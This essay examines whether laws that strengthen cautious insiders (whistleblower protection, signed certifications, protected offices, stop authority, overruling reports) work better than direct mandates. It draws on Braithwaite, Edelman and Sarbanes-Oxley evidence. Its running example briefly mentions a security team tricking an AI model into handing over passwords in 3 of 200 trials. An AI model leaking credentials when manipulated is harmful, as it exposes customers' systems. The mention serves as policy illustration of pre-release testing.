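# Regulating firms by strengthening their internal dissenters: does it work better than direct mandates?

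## What does it mean to regulate a firm through its own cautious employees?

Most safety regulation requires a firm to do specific things, such as pass a test, install a guard or obtain a licence. Insider-empowering rules instead leave the decision to the firm and strengthen its internal dissenters, the employees or officers (such as security officers or risk managers) who tend to argue for more caution than management wants. Such a rule may forbid the firm to dismiss dissenters for objecting, or may let them halt the work. Accounting, banking, drug testing and mining have had rules like these for years, and California wrote one into its AI law in 2025.

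Suppose an AI developer plans to release a model on Monday that can work on its own inside a customer's computer systems. At the launch meeting, the head of security asks for a month's delay. Her team tricked the model into handing over passwords in 3 of 200 trials, and she wants to fix the fault and test again. The head of product wants to keep the date. He thinks the trials were contrived and the existing filters would probably catch a real attack, and a competitor is releasing a similar model the same week. Both positions are reasonable. The chief executive listens and decides to launch. If no law applies, the head of security can keep arguing or resign.

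The company in this scene is a frontier developer, meaning one that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. California's statute on such companies, *California SB 53* (2025, archived by AGORA), defines them as those that train a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. It classes a frontier developer as "large" if the company and its affiliates took in more than $500 million in the previous year. Many of these companies have a safety framework, a published set of rules for testing their models and deciding when a risk is too high to proceed. The evaluation group METR introduced the idea in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have published one. The head of security can cite the framework, but the company wrote it and can amend it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025)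 noted that releasing a model in breach of the company's own safety policy might not violate any existing law. California has since made compliance a legal duty for large developers.

### Five forms of rule

Certification means that a named officer signs a personal statement that a report or control is sound, and faces penalties if the statement is knowingly false. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires this of American executives for their companies' accounts. The criminologist Braithwaite (1982) described an earlier, similar rule from pollution law in *Enforced Self-Regulation*, under which a company that stores oil needs a professional engineer to attest that its spill plan follows good engineering practice. Under such a rule, the chief executive at the launch meeting would have to sign a statement that the safeguards are adequate minutes after hearing about three failures, and would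 find it harder to rely on the product head's "probably".

Whistleblower protection applies after the meeting. It forbids dismissal, demotion or other retaliation against an employee who makes certain kinds of report, inside the firm or to an authority. Under the California statute, for instance, a frontier developer may not punish its safety staff for telling the state attorney general about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The head of security might not qualify, because a model that occasionally leaks passwords may fall well short of a catastrophic risk, which the AGORA text defines as one involving death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than a billion dollars of damage.

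A protected office is a post that the law requires and shields, for example through a reporting line to the board or limits on dismissal. American drug-testing laboratories must have a quality assurance unit that reports to the company's management. The company is at fault if its managers do not know about a violation the unit found. Braithwaite recounts that industry opposed sharing these reports with government inspectors, arguing that the unit would stop being frank with its own managers. The Food and Drug Administration accepted the point and told its inspectors not to ask for the findings in routine visits. With an office like this, the head of security would still lose the argument on Friday, but the company could not abolish her post, and directors would have heard her reasons directly from her.

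Stop authority goes further. It gives a named insider the legal power to halt or refuse an activity, and management cannot simply override the decision. In American coal mines, a designated miner checks each working area in the three hours before a shift and posts a danger sign to keep the crew out of any place he finds hazardous. Some drug companies have voluntarily adopted something similar. Their quality control director signs a written decision on every batch, and only the company president can reverse it, also in writing. A head of security with stop authority could hold a launch until she approved it, without having to persuade anyone.

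The last form, the overruling report, leaves management free to reject an objection but requires someone to report the rejection to a regulator or the board. European Union law requires such reports from clearing houses, the firms that stand between buyers and sellers in financial markets. Under Article 28 in the rulebook published by ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, a clearing house whose board decides against the advice of its risk committee must promptly inform the regulators and explain why. The article also creates a protected office, since it requires an independent board member to chair the committee and bars management from influencing its advice.

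Braithwaite proposed a harsher version four decades ago. The firm's compliance director would have to report every case in which management overruled the compliance staff, and failing to do so would be a crime. In return, the staff's routine reports would stay secret as long as management followed their advice. Braithwaite intended this secrecy to address the problem of frankness in the drug laboratories. In the launch meeting, the chief executive could still approve the Monday launch, but the compliance director would then have to send the regulator a letter describing the three failures.

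### How a direct mandate differs

A direct mandate requires or forbids specific conduct by the firm, such as passing a test before launch or holding a licence. Suppose the law requires the model to pass a test for password theft. If the model fails, the firm cannot launch it, whatever the product head argues. If it passes, the head of security's 3 in 200 figure has no legal force, however worrying she finds it. Under a licensing law, the regulator chooses the launch date.

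Congress is considering several such mandates and has enacted none. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals. The MONITOR Act would create a licensing system in which no advanced model could be released without approval. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would require models to meet government safety standards and would place government evaluators inside the companies to test models before the companies used or released them. The FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards, though it too would let the government block a dangerous model. The evaluators in the SAFE draft would not be internal dissenters, because the government would employ them and the chief executive could not promote or dismiss them.

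The two approaches overlap somewhat. California, for example, requires a firm to follow its own safety framework, so the firm writes the content of its own mandate. Braithwaite called this kind of arrangement enforced self-regulation, although in his version an agency would approve each company's rules before they took effect and send weak ones back.

### Why legislators look inside the firm

One reason to regulate a firm through its own employees is that they can find out more than government inspectors can. Braithwaite drew on interviews with more than 200 senior executives. At one drug company's Australian subsidiary, the parent company's own inspectors came unannounced twice a year, usually three of them for over a week. The government sent one inspector for one day a year, and employees knew about the visit in advance. An American executive told him that staff had instructions to answer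 only the questions that government inspectors asked, whereas the company's compliance people could "ask anyone anything and expect an answer". These examples are testimony from one industry, much of it from the people whose work it flatters, but the mechanism is plausible. At an AI developer, the head of security is the person who knows about the 3 in 200 on Friday.

AI staff have also claimed that they see danger first. In an open letter in June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked for a right to warn the public (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). Ordinary whistleblower law did little for them, because it protects people who report violations of the law, and the risks they feared were not yet illegal. But Bommasani and colleagues observe that citizens, journalists and academics are often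 the first to identify harms from a technology, and they argue that developers alone cannot fully understand the risks of their own models. Insiders probably have the greatest advantage before release, when hardly anyone else has access to the model and a delay does the most good.

The other standard reason is the pace of the technology. A statute tends to fix safety methods as they stand in the year it is written. Braithwaite gave the example of a newly discovered industrial carcinogen, for which officials can spend years redrafting a general rule to meet the objections of every affected industry. Senator Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, wrote that AI was advancing far more rapidly than people had assumed. Hashim and colleagues think the biggest problem with the SAFE draft is that most of its measures would take effect only after 18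 months. The head of security's objection concerns a fault that her team found last week, which no legislature had to foresee. Still, this argument applies only to standards fixed in the statute itself. Congress could let an agency write the standards and revise them every few months, if it gave the agency enough staff.

Politics also plays a part. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, California's bill lost a requirement for independent audits from 2030 in an effort to address opponents' concerns. The bill kept its whistleblower protections. The federal approach remains self-regulation. In September 2026, Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that six companies had signed an accord with the White House on internal controls and independent audits. Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors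 to 'monitor model safety'* that the deadline for hiring outside auditors was 31 December, with control standards and board reviews due in January.

Firms may well accept rules that empower insiders more readily than mandates because those rules constrain them less, which is a reason to examine the evidence closely. Some advocates already rank mandates first. In a letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation and other groups called binding government standards the "necessary foundation" of a federal law and listed whistleblower protections among the other measures that deserve attention (ARI, 2026).

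### What "works better" has to mean

A rule that strengthens the head of security will probably cause more delays. More delays alone are little evidence that the rule works, since a company could also get them by delaying launches at random. A fair comparison would count at least how many harmful launches the rule delays and how many harmless ones.

Suppose that 5 of every 100 launches would do serious harm. Rule A delays 4 of those 5, and also 40 of the 95 harmless ones. Rule B delays 3 of the 5 and only 5 of the 95. Rule A therefore catches one more harmful launch but delays 35 more harmless ones. If every delay lasts a month, A is better only if catching that extra launch is worth more than 35 months of waiting. Most people would accept that trade for a model that might help someone build a biological weapon, but not for a photo editor. Rules of this type can cause excess caution, and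 Braithwaite conceded that a duty to report could give compliance directors so much influence that management let itself be pushed further than the rules were meant to push it.

The third test is cost, which includes salaries, paperwork and the regulator's own time but not delay. Mine-safety officials told Braithwaite that they could approve most company-written safety plans in a couple of working days each, but that an innovative plan might take up to thirty. Outside review gets more expensive when the thing under review is new, as frontier models usually are.

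The fourth is resistance to a determined management. The important case is a chief executive who badly wants a launch and regards the head of security as an obstacle, because almost any rule will look good at a company whose chief executive already listens to her. Management can cut her budget, refuse her travel requests or reshuffle her staff, which Braithwaite lists among the ways to pressure a compliance team without changing its formal independence. This can end in symbolic compliance, where a firm creates the offices and procedures that a law requires but makes decisions as before. Braithwaite thought the danger real but overstated, because he had seen many drug companies in which tough compliance groups frequently won. Management can also resist direct mandates, since a firm's lawyers can search a long rule for loopholes and its engineers can tune a model to pass a known test.

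### Two ways to measure the effect of a law

Researchers can rarely assign laws to firms at random, so they look for situations that come close. Two designs recur in the evidence.

The first is difference-in-differences. Imagine that Ohio passes a law in 2030 protecting heads of security from dismissal, and Michigan does not. Before the law, software firms in Ohio delayed 10 of every 100 launches, and afterwards they delay 18. It would be a mistake to credit the law with all 8, because something else may have made firms everywhere more careful. In Michigan the figure rose from 12 to 15 over the same years. The estimate subtracts one change from the other:

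(18 − 10) − (15 − 12) = 5 more delays per 100 launches.

The method is valid only if, without the law, Ohio's firms would have followed the same trend as Michigan's. That is doubtful if Ohio passed its law because of a scandal at a local company, since the scandal may have frightened Ohio's firms even without the law.

Regression discontinuity instead compares firms just above and below a cutoff. Suppose the law covers only firms with 250 or more employees. Firms with 240 to 249 employees delay 11 of every 100 launches, and firms with 250 to 259 delay 16. Firms so close in size should be similar in other respects, so the difference of 5 launches per 100 is a reasonable estimate of the law's effect. (In practice, researchers fit a trend on each side and measure the gap between the two trends at the cutoff.) The design fails if firms can choose their side, for example by refusing to hire a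 250th employee. Even when the design works, its estimate applies to firms near the cutoff and is weak evidence about a company with 20,000 employees.

With either design, researchers cannot tell a harmful launch from a harmless one, because a product that the firm fixed during a month's delay looks the same afterwards as one that never needed fixing. Studies therefore use proxies such as corrected accounts, bank losses or data breaches. Researchers could in principle use California's $500 million threshold for the second design, but only a handful of companies train frontier models and the statute is barely a year old, so for now the usable measurements come from older laws in other industries.

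## Why would legal standing for one employee change what a firm does?

Legal standing for the head of security can change what the firm does only by changing what she or the chief executive stands to lose, because it gives her no new facts about the model. She already knows of a danger, here the 3 failures in 200 trials, and decides whether to object or keep quiet. If she objects in a lasting form, such as a signed memo, she creates a record. If the launch later does serious harm, a prosecutor or a victim's lawyer can use that record to show that management knew, so the memo makes launching legally riskier for management.

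The five forms of rule act at different points in this sequence. Whistleblower protection and certification affect whether the employee objects. A protected office makes it more likely that someone with her knowledge is at the meeting, and an overruling report sends the record outside the firm. Stop authority lets her halt the work without changing management's view of the cost.

### When the insider speaks

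Some purely illustrative figures help here. Let q be the chance that the launch does serious harm. If it does and she has kept quiet, blame reaches her with probability s and costs her L in fines, legal fees and reputation. Silence therefore costs her q·s·L on average. If she objects, management retaliates with probability r, and she loses C in future earnings. Assuming that an objection on file clears her of blame, self-interest leads her to object only if

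q·s·L > r·C.

With q at 2%, s at 0.5 and L at $5 million, silence costs her 0.02 × 0.5 × $5 million = $50,000. If r, the chance of retaliation, is 0.3 and C is $1 million, objecting costs her $300,000, so she stays silent. If a whistleblower law cuts r to 0.04, objecting costs her $40,000, so she writes the memo.

It would be hard to get the same result by threatening her. With r still at 0.3, the penalty L would have to exceed $30 million, which is more than most heads of security could pay. Even if blame were certain to reach her, silence would cost her only $100,000. A bigger penalty also would not reduce the pressure a chief executive can put on a subordinate to sign anyway, which Friedman has modelled for finance chiefs. Penalties on insiders probably work best when they already have some protection.

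The same inequality implies that she objects when the chance of serious harm, q, is greater than r·C/(s·L). This threshold is 12% without the law and 1.6% with it. If legislators cut r further, to 0.004, she would object to any launch with more than a 0.16% chance of serious harm, or about 1 in 600. Management would then receive a memo before almost every launch and would learn little from any one of them.

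People also object for reasons other than self-protection. In the drug industry, Braithwaite found that compliance staff generally earned prestige and promotion by finding and correcting problems. A head of security who valued doing her job properly at more than $250,000 would object even without the law. Legal protection matters most for people who are worried about the danger, but not quite enough to risk their careers.

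### When management listens

Suppose that launching now instead of next month is worth $20 million to the firm, but carries a 0.02 chance of serious harm that the extra month would remove. If the launch does serious harm and a court holds the firm liable, the firm pays $2 billion. Without a written objection, the chance of being held liable for the harm is 0.2, because the firm can plausibly say that nobody foresaw the problem. The expected cost of launching now is 0.02 × 0.2 × $2 billion = $8 million, which is less than the $20 million gain, so the firm launches. A written objection raises the chance of liability to 0.6 and the expected cost to $24 million, so the firm waits.

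The memo changes management's decision from launching to waiting only when q is between about 1.7% and 5%. Above 5%, the chief executive would have waited anyway, and below about 1.7%, he will launch over her objection. If the $2 billion is the true harm to the public and the $20 million is a true benefit, waiting is worthwhile whenever q is above 1%. So even if her objection is perfectly documented, the firm will still go ahead with launches where q is between 1% and about 1.7%, which do more harm than good on average.

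If no law makes the firm pay for this kind of harm, the expected cost is zero both without the memo (0.02 × 0.2 × $0) and with it (0.02 × 0.6 × $0), so the chief executive can file the memo and launch. In this model, an insider's objection raises the firm's expected cost only when the law already makes the firm liable for the harm.

Langevoort writes in *Cultures of Compliance* (2016) that scholars widely agree the penalty a firm can expect is lower than the one that would make it as careful as the public would want. Regulators have limited resources and fail to detect many violations. For foreign bribery, Langevoort cites an estimate by Jonathan Karpoff and colleagues that average sanctions are a ninth of what they should be, given how rarely the authorities catch anyone. If liability in the launch example were also a ninth of its proper size, or about $222 million, the memo would raise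 the expected cost from $0.9 million to $2.7 million, and the firm would still launch.

Managers may also misjudge the liability, or not care about it. As Langevoort points out, a violation may benefit them now, while the sanction comes later, if at all. A chief executive who expects to leave next year with a bonus tied to this year's sales may give little weight to a lawsuit in 2031.

An objection can also work by informing the chief executive, who may believe the product head's estimate that the danger is 0.5%. Suppose that a disaster would cost the firm $1.5 billion in lost customers whether or not anyone sued. The expected loss is $7.5 million at 0.5% and $30 million at 2%. If the head of security persuades the chief executive that the true figure is 2%, he should wait, whether or not the objection is recorded or could reach a court. But management can ignore a warning if the people giving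 it have no one else to take it to. Braithwaite gives the example of MER/29, a drug made by Richardson-Merrell. Two competitors tested it and found it dangerous. They had no industry body to send their results to, so they warned only Richardson-Merrell, which ignored them.

### Braithwaite's design for making the record hard to avoid

Even if nobody ever reads the memo in court, it costs the firm $12 million, because the firm waits instead of making a launch that would otherwise be worth that much ($20 million less $8 million). Management would therefore pay up to $12 million not to receive the memo. It could ask staff to raise concerns by telephone or stop funding tests that might fail. Langevoort cites Jennifer Arlen's analysis of a related problem, in which strict corporate liability can discourage firms from looking for wrongdoing because what they find may create liability that would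 otherwise never have come to light.

Enforced self-regulation, which Braithwaite proposed in 1982, would close off many of these escapes. Each company would write its own rules, and an agency would approve them if they met minimum standards set by the legislature. Citizens' groups could comment before approval. The company would then have to set up and pay for an independent inspection group, and breaking the approved rules would be an offence, as though the legislature had written them. Breaking such rules had already been punished in coal mining, where a court sentenced an official of the Vanhoose Coal Company to sixty days in prison for ignoring the company's own approved roof-support plan. The roof fell and killed a miner. Braithwaite knew of no other executive imprisoned on this basis.

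Under this design, the company is liable for breaking its own rules, and the objection depends on that liability. For example, an AI developer's approved rules might promise to fix any fault that exposes customers' passwords. Launching with such a fault would then be an offence, even if no other law covered leaked passwords.

The compliance director would already face prosecution for failing to report an overruling. To make silence even riskier, Braithwaite suggested that directors sign a quarterly declaration that the company had fixed or reported every violation the inspection group had found. Government inspectors would spend most of their time checking that this group was independent and counting how many violators the company had disciplined. The agency would concentrate its few prosecutors on companies that continually and irresponsibly disregarded their own compliance staff.

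Unlike a memo kept on file, an overruling report to the regulator can cost the company money before any harm occurs. For a less dangerous launch, with q at 1%, the expected cost with the memo alone is $12 million, and the firm launches. If the report also brings a 30% chance of an investigation costing $40 million, the expected cost rises by $12 million to $24 million, and the firm waits.

Braithwaite thought compliance would become the easiest course for most companies. His example was Allied Chemical's pollution of the James River with Kepone, a pesticide. Kepone earned its maker only $600,000 a year in profit, and the pollution eventually cost Allied almost $30 million, or fifty years of those profits. The chief executive did not know what Kepone was until the scandal broke. Braithwaite had little doubt that an internal group threatening to report the violations would have stopped them.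 That is plausible, but he picked the case knowing how it ended. In 1970, a manager weighing $600,000 a year against a small chance of prosecution might have accepted the risk.

He also mentioned weaker options, such as a legal requirement that the compliance group report overrulings to the board of directors or to an audit committee of outside directors. The chief executive would find these directors harder to pressure than his own staff, but they share the firm's interest in keeping the matter quiet. If the harm would fall on the public and the firm would not have to pay for it, the board has little more reason than the chief executive to stop the launch.

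#### What inside inspectors can do

Much of the case for the scheme depends on how much insiders can find out. One advantage is that they can inspect a larger share of firms. In 1968 the National Association of Securities Dealers, an industry body, inspected 45% of its member firms. The next year the Securities and Exchange Commission, the government regulator, inspected 5.5% of the dealers who were not members.

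Insiders can also use methods that an outside inspector cannot. A quality manager told Braithwaite that he suspected his laboratory staff of ignoring bad results. If a drug sample tested at 80% strength, they might assume the test was wrong and write down 100%. He began slipping weak samples in among the others to see whether staff would report them. Government inspectors had no legal authority to do this. A medical director elsewhere suspected a scientist of running 10 trials and inventing another 90. He could check how many animals had left the animal store and how much of the drug was missing without alarming the scientist into pouring the unused drug down the sink.

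A company can also discipline an employee more easily than the state can, because it doesn't have to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. It usually knows whom to punish. Braithwaite concluded that drug companies kept one set of records to assign blame internally and another to obscure it from outsiders.

All of this shows that insiders are more capable, but not that they are willing, as he acknowledged. A purely voluntary programme will stop violations that cost the company money and some that cost it nothing. It may also stop a few profitable ones for the sake of morale. He expected management to ignore most other recommendations, so he wanted the duty to report.

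#### What Braithwaite conceded

Braithwaite could answer some objections only by pointing out that other systems have the same problems. Companies would write gaps into their rules, and their lawyers would study the drafts more closely than any official. He had no satisfactory answer to this, except that firms already exploit the complexity of ordinary law. An agency would also have to examine thousands of sets of rules. He guessed that this would cost less than the simplicity of company-specific rules would save, and argued that cheaper enforcement would more than cover any shortfall.

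Braithwaite also saw that regulators might strike cosy deals with individual firms, so he did not want companies to negotiate everything. He thought the maximum level of dust in a coal mine, for instance, should be one national figure, and that a mine that could not meet it should close. He would also have kept direct government inspection for small firms, which cannot support an independent compliance unit, and some of it for large ones, to keep their compliance groups alert. Because his scheme combines mandates with insiders, it offers little support for replacing one with the other.

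Readers of his drafts worried most about the independence of compliance staff, and he agreed that no law could guarantee it. Staff may put the firm's goals first out of loyalty, or a marketing manager with a product in short supply may press the quality manager to pass a batch that is almost good enough. He proposed that compliance superiors, not the head of the local subsidiary, should hire and fire compliance staff and set their bonuses, and that a company might have to give the regulator its reasons for dismissing its compliance director. In the model, these measures lower r, the chance of retaliation, but they don't help if the director no longer wants to object.

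Braithwaite's later work weakens one part of the argument. In *Maximal Accountability with Minimally Sufficient Punishment* (2022), he wrote that there was little evidence that punishing corporations deters them, and much stronger evidence for detecting offences and responding with a mix of measures. The overruling report depends partly on fear of prosecution, so this is a reason to expect less deterrence from it, though it could still help a good deal in detecting offences.

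### Why a chief executive might listen without any law

Some of Braithwaite's critics assumed that a compliance group would always lose to the chief executive. He replied that chief executives, like politicians, cannot keep antagonising groups whose help they will need later. Economists have since formalised this idea.

Acharya, Myers and Rajan (2009), in *The Internal Governance of Firms*, consider a selfish chief executive who is about to retire. He could take all of this year's cash, but he needs his deputy to work hard this year, and she will do so only if she expects to take over a firm worth running. Suppose, as an illustration, that the firm makes $10 million if she works hard and $4 million if she does not, and that she will work hard only if he leaves $3 million invested. He can take $7 million if he invests and $4 million if he does not, so he invests even though he doesn't care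 about the future.

This result requires capital and effort to be complements, meaning that an extra dollar of investment makes the junior manager's effort more valuable to her. The effect is strongest when both she and the chief executive contribute to the firm's income. If the firm would make $9 million without her effort, he has no reason to leave her anything. If nearly all the income depends on her, she gains little from learning the firm's business, because what she learns will be of little use once she is chief executive.

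Acharya and colleagues call this check "an uncoordinated, even implicit, strike", in which subordinates stop trying without filing a complaint or going to a regulator. The researchers assume that subordinates have a future in the firm. They support this by showing that nearly 80% of new chief executives at large American companies came from the previous year's top executives, who were on average four years younger than their chief. These figures make the account plausible, but they do not test whether subordinates actually restrain the chief executive.

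Rajan (2009) wrote in *Internal Governance of Firms*, a short summary of the work, that subordinates can make a chief executive act in a "more public-spirited and far-sighted way". The far-sighted part follows from the model, but the public-spirited part follows only if the public's interest and the firm's future coincide. A deputy who hopes to run the company in five years (at an AI developer, perhaps the head of product) will resist a launch that could bankrupt it, but may well support one that would harm strangers and leave the company unhurt.

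Acharya and colleagues also add outside control to the model, in the form of shareholders who know nothing about operations and can only threaten to seize the firm. In one numerical example, shareholders able to claim half the value of the firm's capital raise the long-run level of that capital from 0.026 to 0.067, about two and a half times. Without pressure from below, the chief executive would liquidate the firm after one period despite these shareholders. In the model, crude outside pressure and informed inside pressure achieve more together than either does alone, which fits Braithwaite's preference for a mix.

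Landier, Sraer and Thesmar (2005), in *Optimal Dissent in Organizations*, study the value of disagreement itself. In their model, an informed boss chooses a project and a less informed subordinate carries it out, and each may have a favourite. A boss who knows that a reluctant subordinate will work less hard has a reason not to choose a bad project merely because she likes it. The subordinate can therefore trust her orders more. But a subordinate with different tastes also works less eagerly on good projects, so the best amount of dissent is above zero but below the maximum.

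The theory fits the launch meeting imperfectly, because the head of security knows more about the danger than her boss does. The engineers who have to get the model out by Monday are closer to the theory's subordinate. Still, both papers describe a restraint that exists without any statute, so a legal right to object may add little in a firm whose chief executive already depends on cautious people. It may also slow good projects if dissent is already plentiful.

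A statute can also help by making a request legitimate. Thomas Schelling, whose essay Braithwaite discusses, observed that company rules on safety helmets are hard to enforce and work best when management can tell workers the government insists. A head of security who can cite a law may likewise meet less resentment than one who seems to be imposing her own worries on everyone else.

### The theory of symbolic compliance

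The sociologist Lauren Edelman developed the main counter-theory from the history of American civil rights law, beginning with a 1992 article. The Civil Rights Act prohibited discrimination by race, color, religion, sex or national origin but did not clearly define discrimination. Employers therefore had to work out for themselves what it meant and how to measure compliance, according to the summary of her argument in Talking About Organizations' *Organizations and Law*.

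Edelman's later book, *Working Law*, follows what happened next. Personnel managers and lawyers told employers what the law required, and employers copied each other's policies and grievance procedures. Employees took their complaints to these internal procedures, which managers ran with management's usual aims in mind. Over time judges began to defer to the procedures, and eventually they treated having one as evidence of obeying the law. Edelman calls this process legal endogeneity, because the content of the law ends up coming from the firms it governs. Employers need not be cynical for this to happen, and many may sincerely believe that equality at work consists of having a good grievance procedure.

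Now suppose a statute requires AI developers to give safety staff "appropriate independence". Consultants sell every developer the same package of a charter, a hotline and a quarterly meeting. The head of security reports the 3 failures at the meeting. The minutes record that management fully considered her concern, and the developer still launches the model on Monday. If the model later does harm, a judge may treat the charter and the minutes as proof that the developer took care.

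In the earlier example, her memo raised the chance that a court would hold the firm liable from 0.2 to 0.6. Suppose instead that the office's existence alone lowers the initial chance to 0.1, and that an objection management has politely answered raises it only to 0.25. The expected cost of launching is then $4 million without the memo and $10 million with it. Both are well below $20 million, so the same objection no longer delays the launch. The two accounts therefore disagree about how courts and regulators react when a firm has listened to an objection and gone ahead.

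American law gives Edelman's side some support. Krawiec writes in *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* that the law reduces or removes liability for organisations that can show "effective" internal compliance structures, in fields from environmental law to health care, but found little evidence that these structures deter misconduct. Langevoort quotes a compliance officer who said of the company's programme, "We just don't know if it works." He also recounts that Intel won praise for its aggressive antitrust compliance not long before it fell into serious antitrust trouble, and that some people suspected the programme had contributed. One possible reason is moral licensing, in which people who have done something virtuous feel freer to misbehave afterwards.

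Even so, a compliance structure can consist of a training course and a code of conduct, which give nobody the power to object. Krawiec's finding is strong evidence against rules that require an office without specifying its holder's powers, but weaker evidence against letting a mine examiner post a danger sign. Edelman's evidence also comes from a field where outsiders can rarely tell whether an employer has obeyed the law. A collapsed mine roof is easier to recognise than a discriminatory promotion, and when failures are that visible, it is harder for a firm to present a procedure as proof that it works.

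### What each theory predicts

If the liability model is right, rules that empower insiders should change decisions most at firms with a lot to lose in court, and hardly at all where nobody can sue or prosecute. Protecting insiders should produce more objections than penalties alone. There should also be signs of evasion, such as managers avoiding written reports.

Braithwaite's version should produce few reports of executives overruling the compliance director, because most executives would give in rather than let the regulator learn of a dispute. But there would also be few reports if the director had stopped objecting. The number of reports therefore cannot show whether the arrangement works. That evidence has to come from outcomes such as accidents or violations that government inspectors find on their own.

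Acharya and colleagues expect restraint from below to be strongest where employees are young, have skills specific to the firm and can hope for promotion within it. They also expect such firms to spend more on research and use fewer accounting tricks to lift short-term profits. By the same reasoning, insiders should be more likely to prevent harm to the firm itself, such as bank losses, than harm to outsiders. Landier and colleagues would add that strengthening dissenters helps up to a point, after which the harm from delaying good projects outweighs the benefit.

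Edelman's theory implies that firms will create the offices quickly but outcomes will barely change, especially where the law is vague and nobody measures results. Correlations are weak evidence here, because firms that choose to appoint a powerful safety officer were probably careful already. Firms that appointed one only because a law forced them to provide a better test. If accidents or false accounts then fell at those firms, that would count strongly against the theory.

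## Did making executives sign the accounts change who wins the argument?

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after accounting frauds at Enron, WorldCom and other large companies. The act is a test of forced adoption because it required executives at careful and careless companies alike to certify the accounts. The internal dissenter is usually the finance chief, who runs the books and reports to the chief executive. If the signature works as intended, a finance chief who thinks profits are overstated can tell her boss that neither of them can safely sign.

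### What the two executives sign

Section 302, which Justia reproduces, required the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to make the chief executive and finance chief of each public company certify its annual and quarterly reports. Both state that they have read the report, that to their knowledge it contains no materially false statement, and that the figures fairly present the company's finances. They also accept responsibility for internal controls, the checks meant to keep errors and fraud out of the accounts. Finally, they confirm that they have told the auditors and the board's audit committee about serious weaknesses in those controls and any fraud by managers. This disclosure requirement probably helps a dissenter most, because it obliges the finance chief to report certain bad news to the auditors and the committee, rather than only to the chief executive.

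Section 906 is a criminal law, and a Justice Department letter in the Congressional Record (2003) names Senator Joseph Biden as its primary author. It requires the same two people to attach a second written statement to every periodic report that contains financial statements (Justia, *Failure of corporate officers to certify financial reports*, 2021). An executive who certifies a report knowing that it does not meet the section's requirements faces up to $1 million in fines and ten years in prison. If the violation is wilful, the maximum is $5 million and 20 years, according to FindLaw's copy of the section.

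The chief executive of a company with 40 subsidiaries cannot check all their books, so many firms built a chain of lower-level signatures, which Carter Ledyard & Milburn's *SOX302 Certifications* (2020) calls subcertifications. The controller of a Brazilian subsidiary, for example, might certify each quarter that her sales figures are correct and that she has reported every problem she knows of. Her regional director signs for six such subsidiaries, and the finance chief relies on the directors. Signing gives the controller a regular chance to put doubts in writing. It also gives the chief executive 40 signatures to point to if the accounts turn out to be false. A 2004 SEC case signalled that a chief executive needs more than a senior officer's bare assurances.

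### Few prosecutions

The first big test came at HealthSouth, a hospital company in Alabama. In March 2003 two former executives, William Owens and Weston Smith, pleaded guilty to crimes that included breaking the certification rules (Washington Legal Foundation, 2004). That October a grand jury charged the founder and former chief executive, Richard Scrushy, with similar offences, but a trial jury acquitted him in 2005. A defence lawyer told The New York Sun, in *Making Sarbanes Charge Stick Proves Harder Than Expected*, that if the jurors had decided Scrushy knew of the fraud, they would naturally also have found that he filed a false certification. The certification charge therefore added little to the ordinary fraud charges. Section 906 was supposed to make it harder for a chief executive to plead ignorance, but his signature shows only that he vouched for the report, and prosecutors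 still have to prove that he knew it was wrong.

Four years after the Act, Madigan wrote in *SOX* that only a handful of cases had reached court. The closest thing to a count is a 2007 scorecard from a federal task force on corporate fraud, which Plourd reported in the magazine *CFO*. The task force had convicted 1,236 people, including 214 chief executives and presidents and 53 finance chiefs, but only three of the finance chiefs were guilty of direct violations of Sarbanes-Oxley. Prosecutors made more use of a securities fraud offence that the Act also created, which played a role in more than 50 cases. TRAC, which compiles federal enforcement data, counts 25 prosecutions under that offence in the fiscal year to June 2026. Nobody seems to publish a similar series for Section 906.

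The SEC rarely enforces Section 302, although it can bring civil cases and needs to prove only negligence. *Unflexed Muscle* (Steinberg and Steinberg, 2025) found that enforcement against executives of S&P 500 companies was nearly nonexistent. Their summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2025) counts fewer than two dozen actions over false certifications from 2020 to 2024. The SEC filed 784 enforcement actions of all kinds in fiscal 2023 alone. In more than two decades, it has apparently brought one case for knowing misconduct based on the certification alone, and none for negligence. The usual targets run very small companies, and the certification claim usually accompanies a fraud claim.

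The facts in these cases tend to be extreme. In *Executives Charged with Filing False SOX Certifications*, Posner describes a complaint alleging that a company filed forged auditors' reports and that its chief executive signed both the filing and the certification without reading either. Posner points out that the SEC could bring the same charge over much milder conduct.

*Winning an Award Could Set You Free* (Wu, 2020) cites a survey of 169 finance chiefs at public companies, published in 2013, which suggested that about 20% of firms manage their earnings to misrepresent performance, typically by around 10% of earnings per share. The small number of prosecutions therefore may not mean that few executives sign false accounts, although much of this earnings management is probably legal, because accounting rules leave room for judgement. Still, a finance chief who knows how rare prosecutions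 are has little reason to expect prison for signing a doubtful estimate.

### What refusing costs the finance chief

The finance chiefs of WorldCom and HealthSouth admitted taking part in the frauds but testified that domineering chief executives had ordered them to "hit the numbers", as Compliance Week recalls. Because they had a motive to blame their bosses, their testimony alone is weak evidence. In 2011 Feng and colleagues tested the claim by comparing 74 companies that the SEC had accused of manipulating their accounts with similar companies it had not accused. The chief executives of the accused companies had more to gain from a high share price and more power, measured by such things as whether they had founded the company or chaired its board. The finance chiefs had no more to gain than those at the comparison companies. Feng and colleagues concluded that finance chiefs join in because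 they "succumb to CEO pressure". Their evidence covers only firms that the SEC caught, but in a separate survey cited by Wu, 17% of 141 finance chiefs said their chief executive had pressed them in the previous five years to misrepresent results.

Friedman (2014), in *Implications of power*, built a formal model in which the chief executive can press the finance chief to bias a performance measure such as earnings. In this model, the measure is more likely to be biased upward when the chief executive is powerful. The effect of a legal reform also depends on this power, which may help explain why studies of Sarbanes-Oxley disagree.

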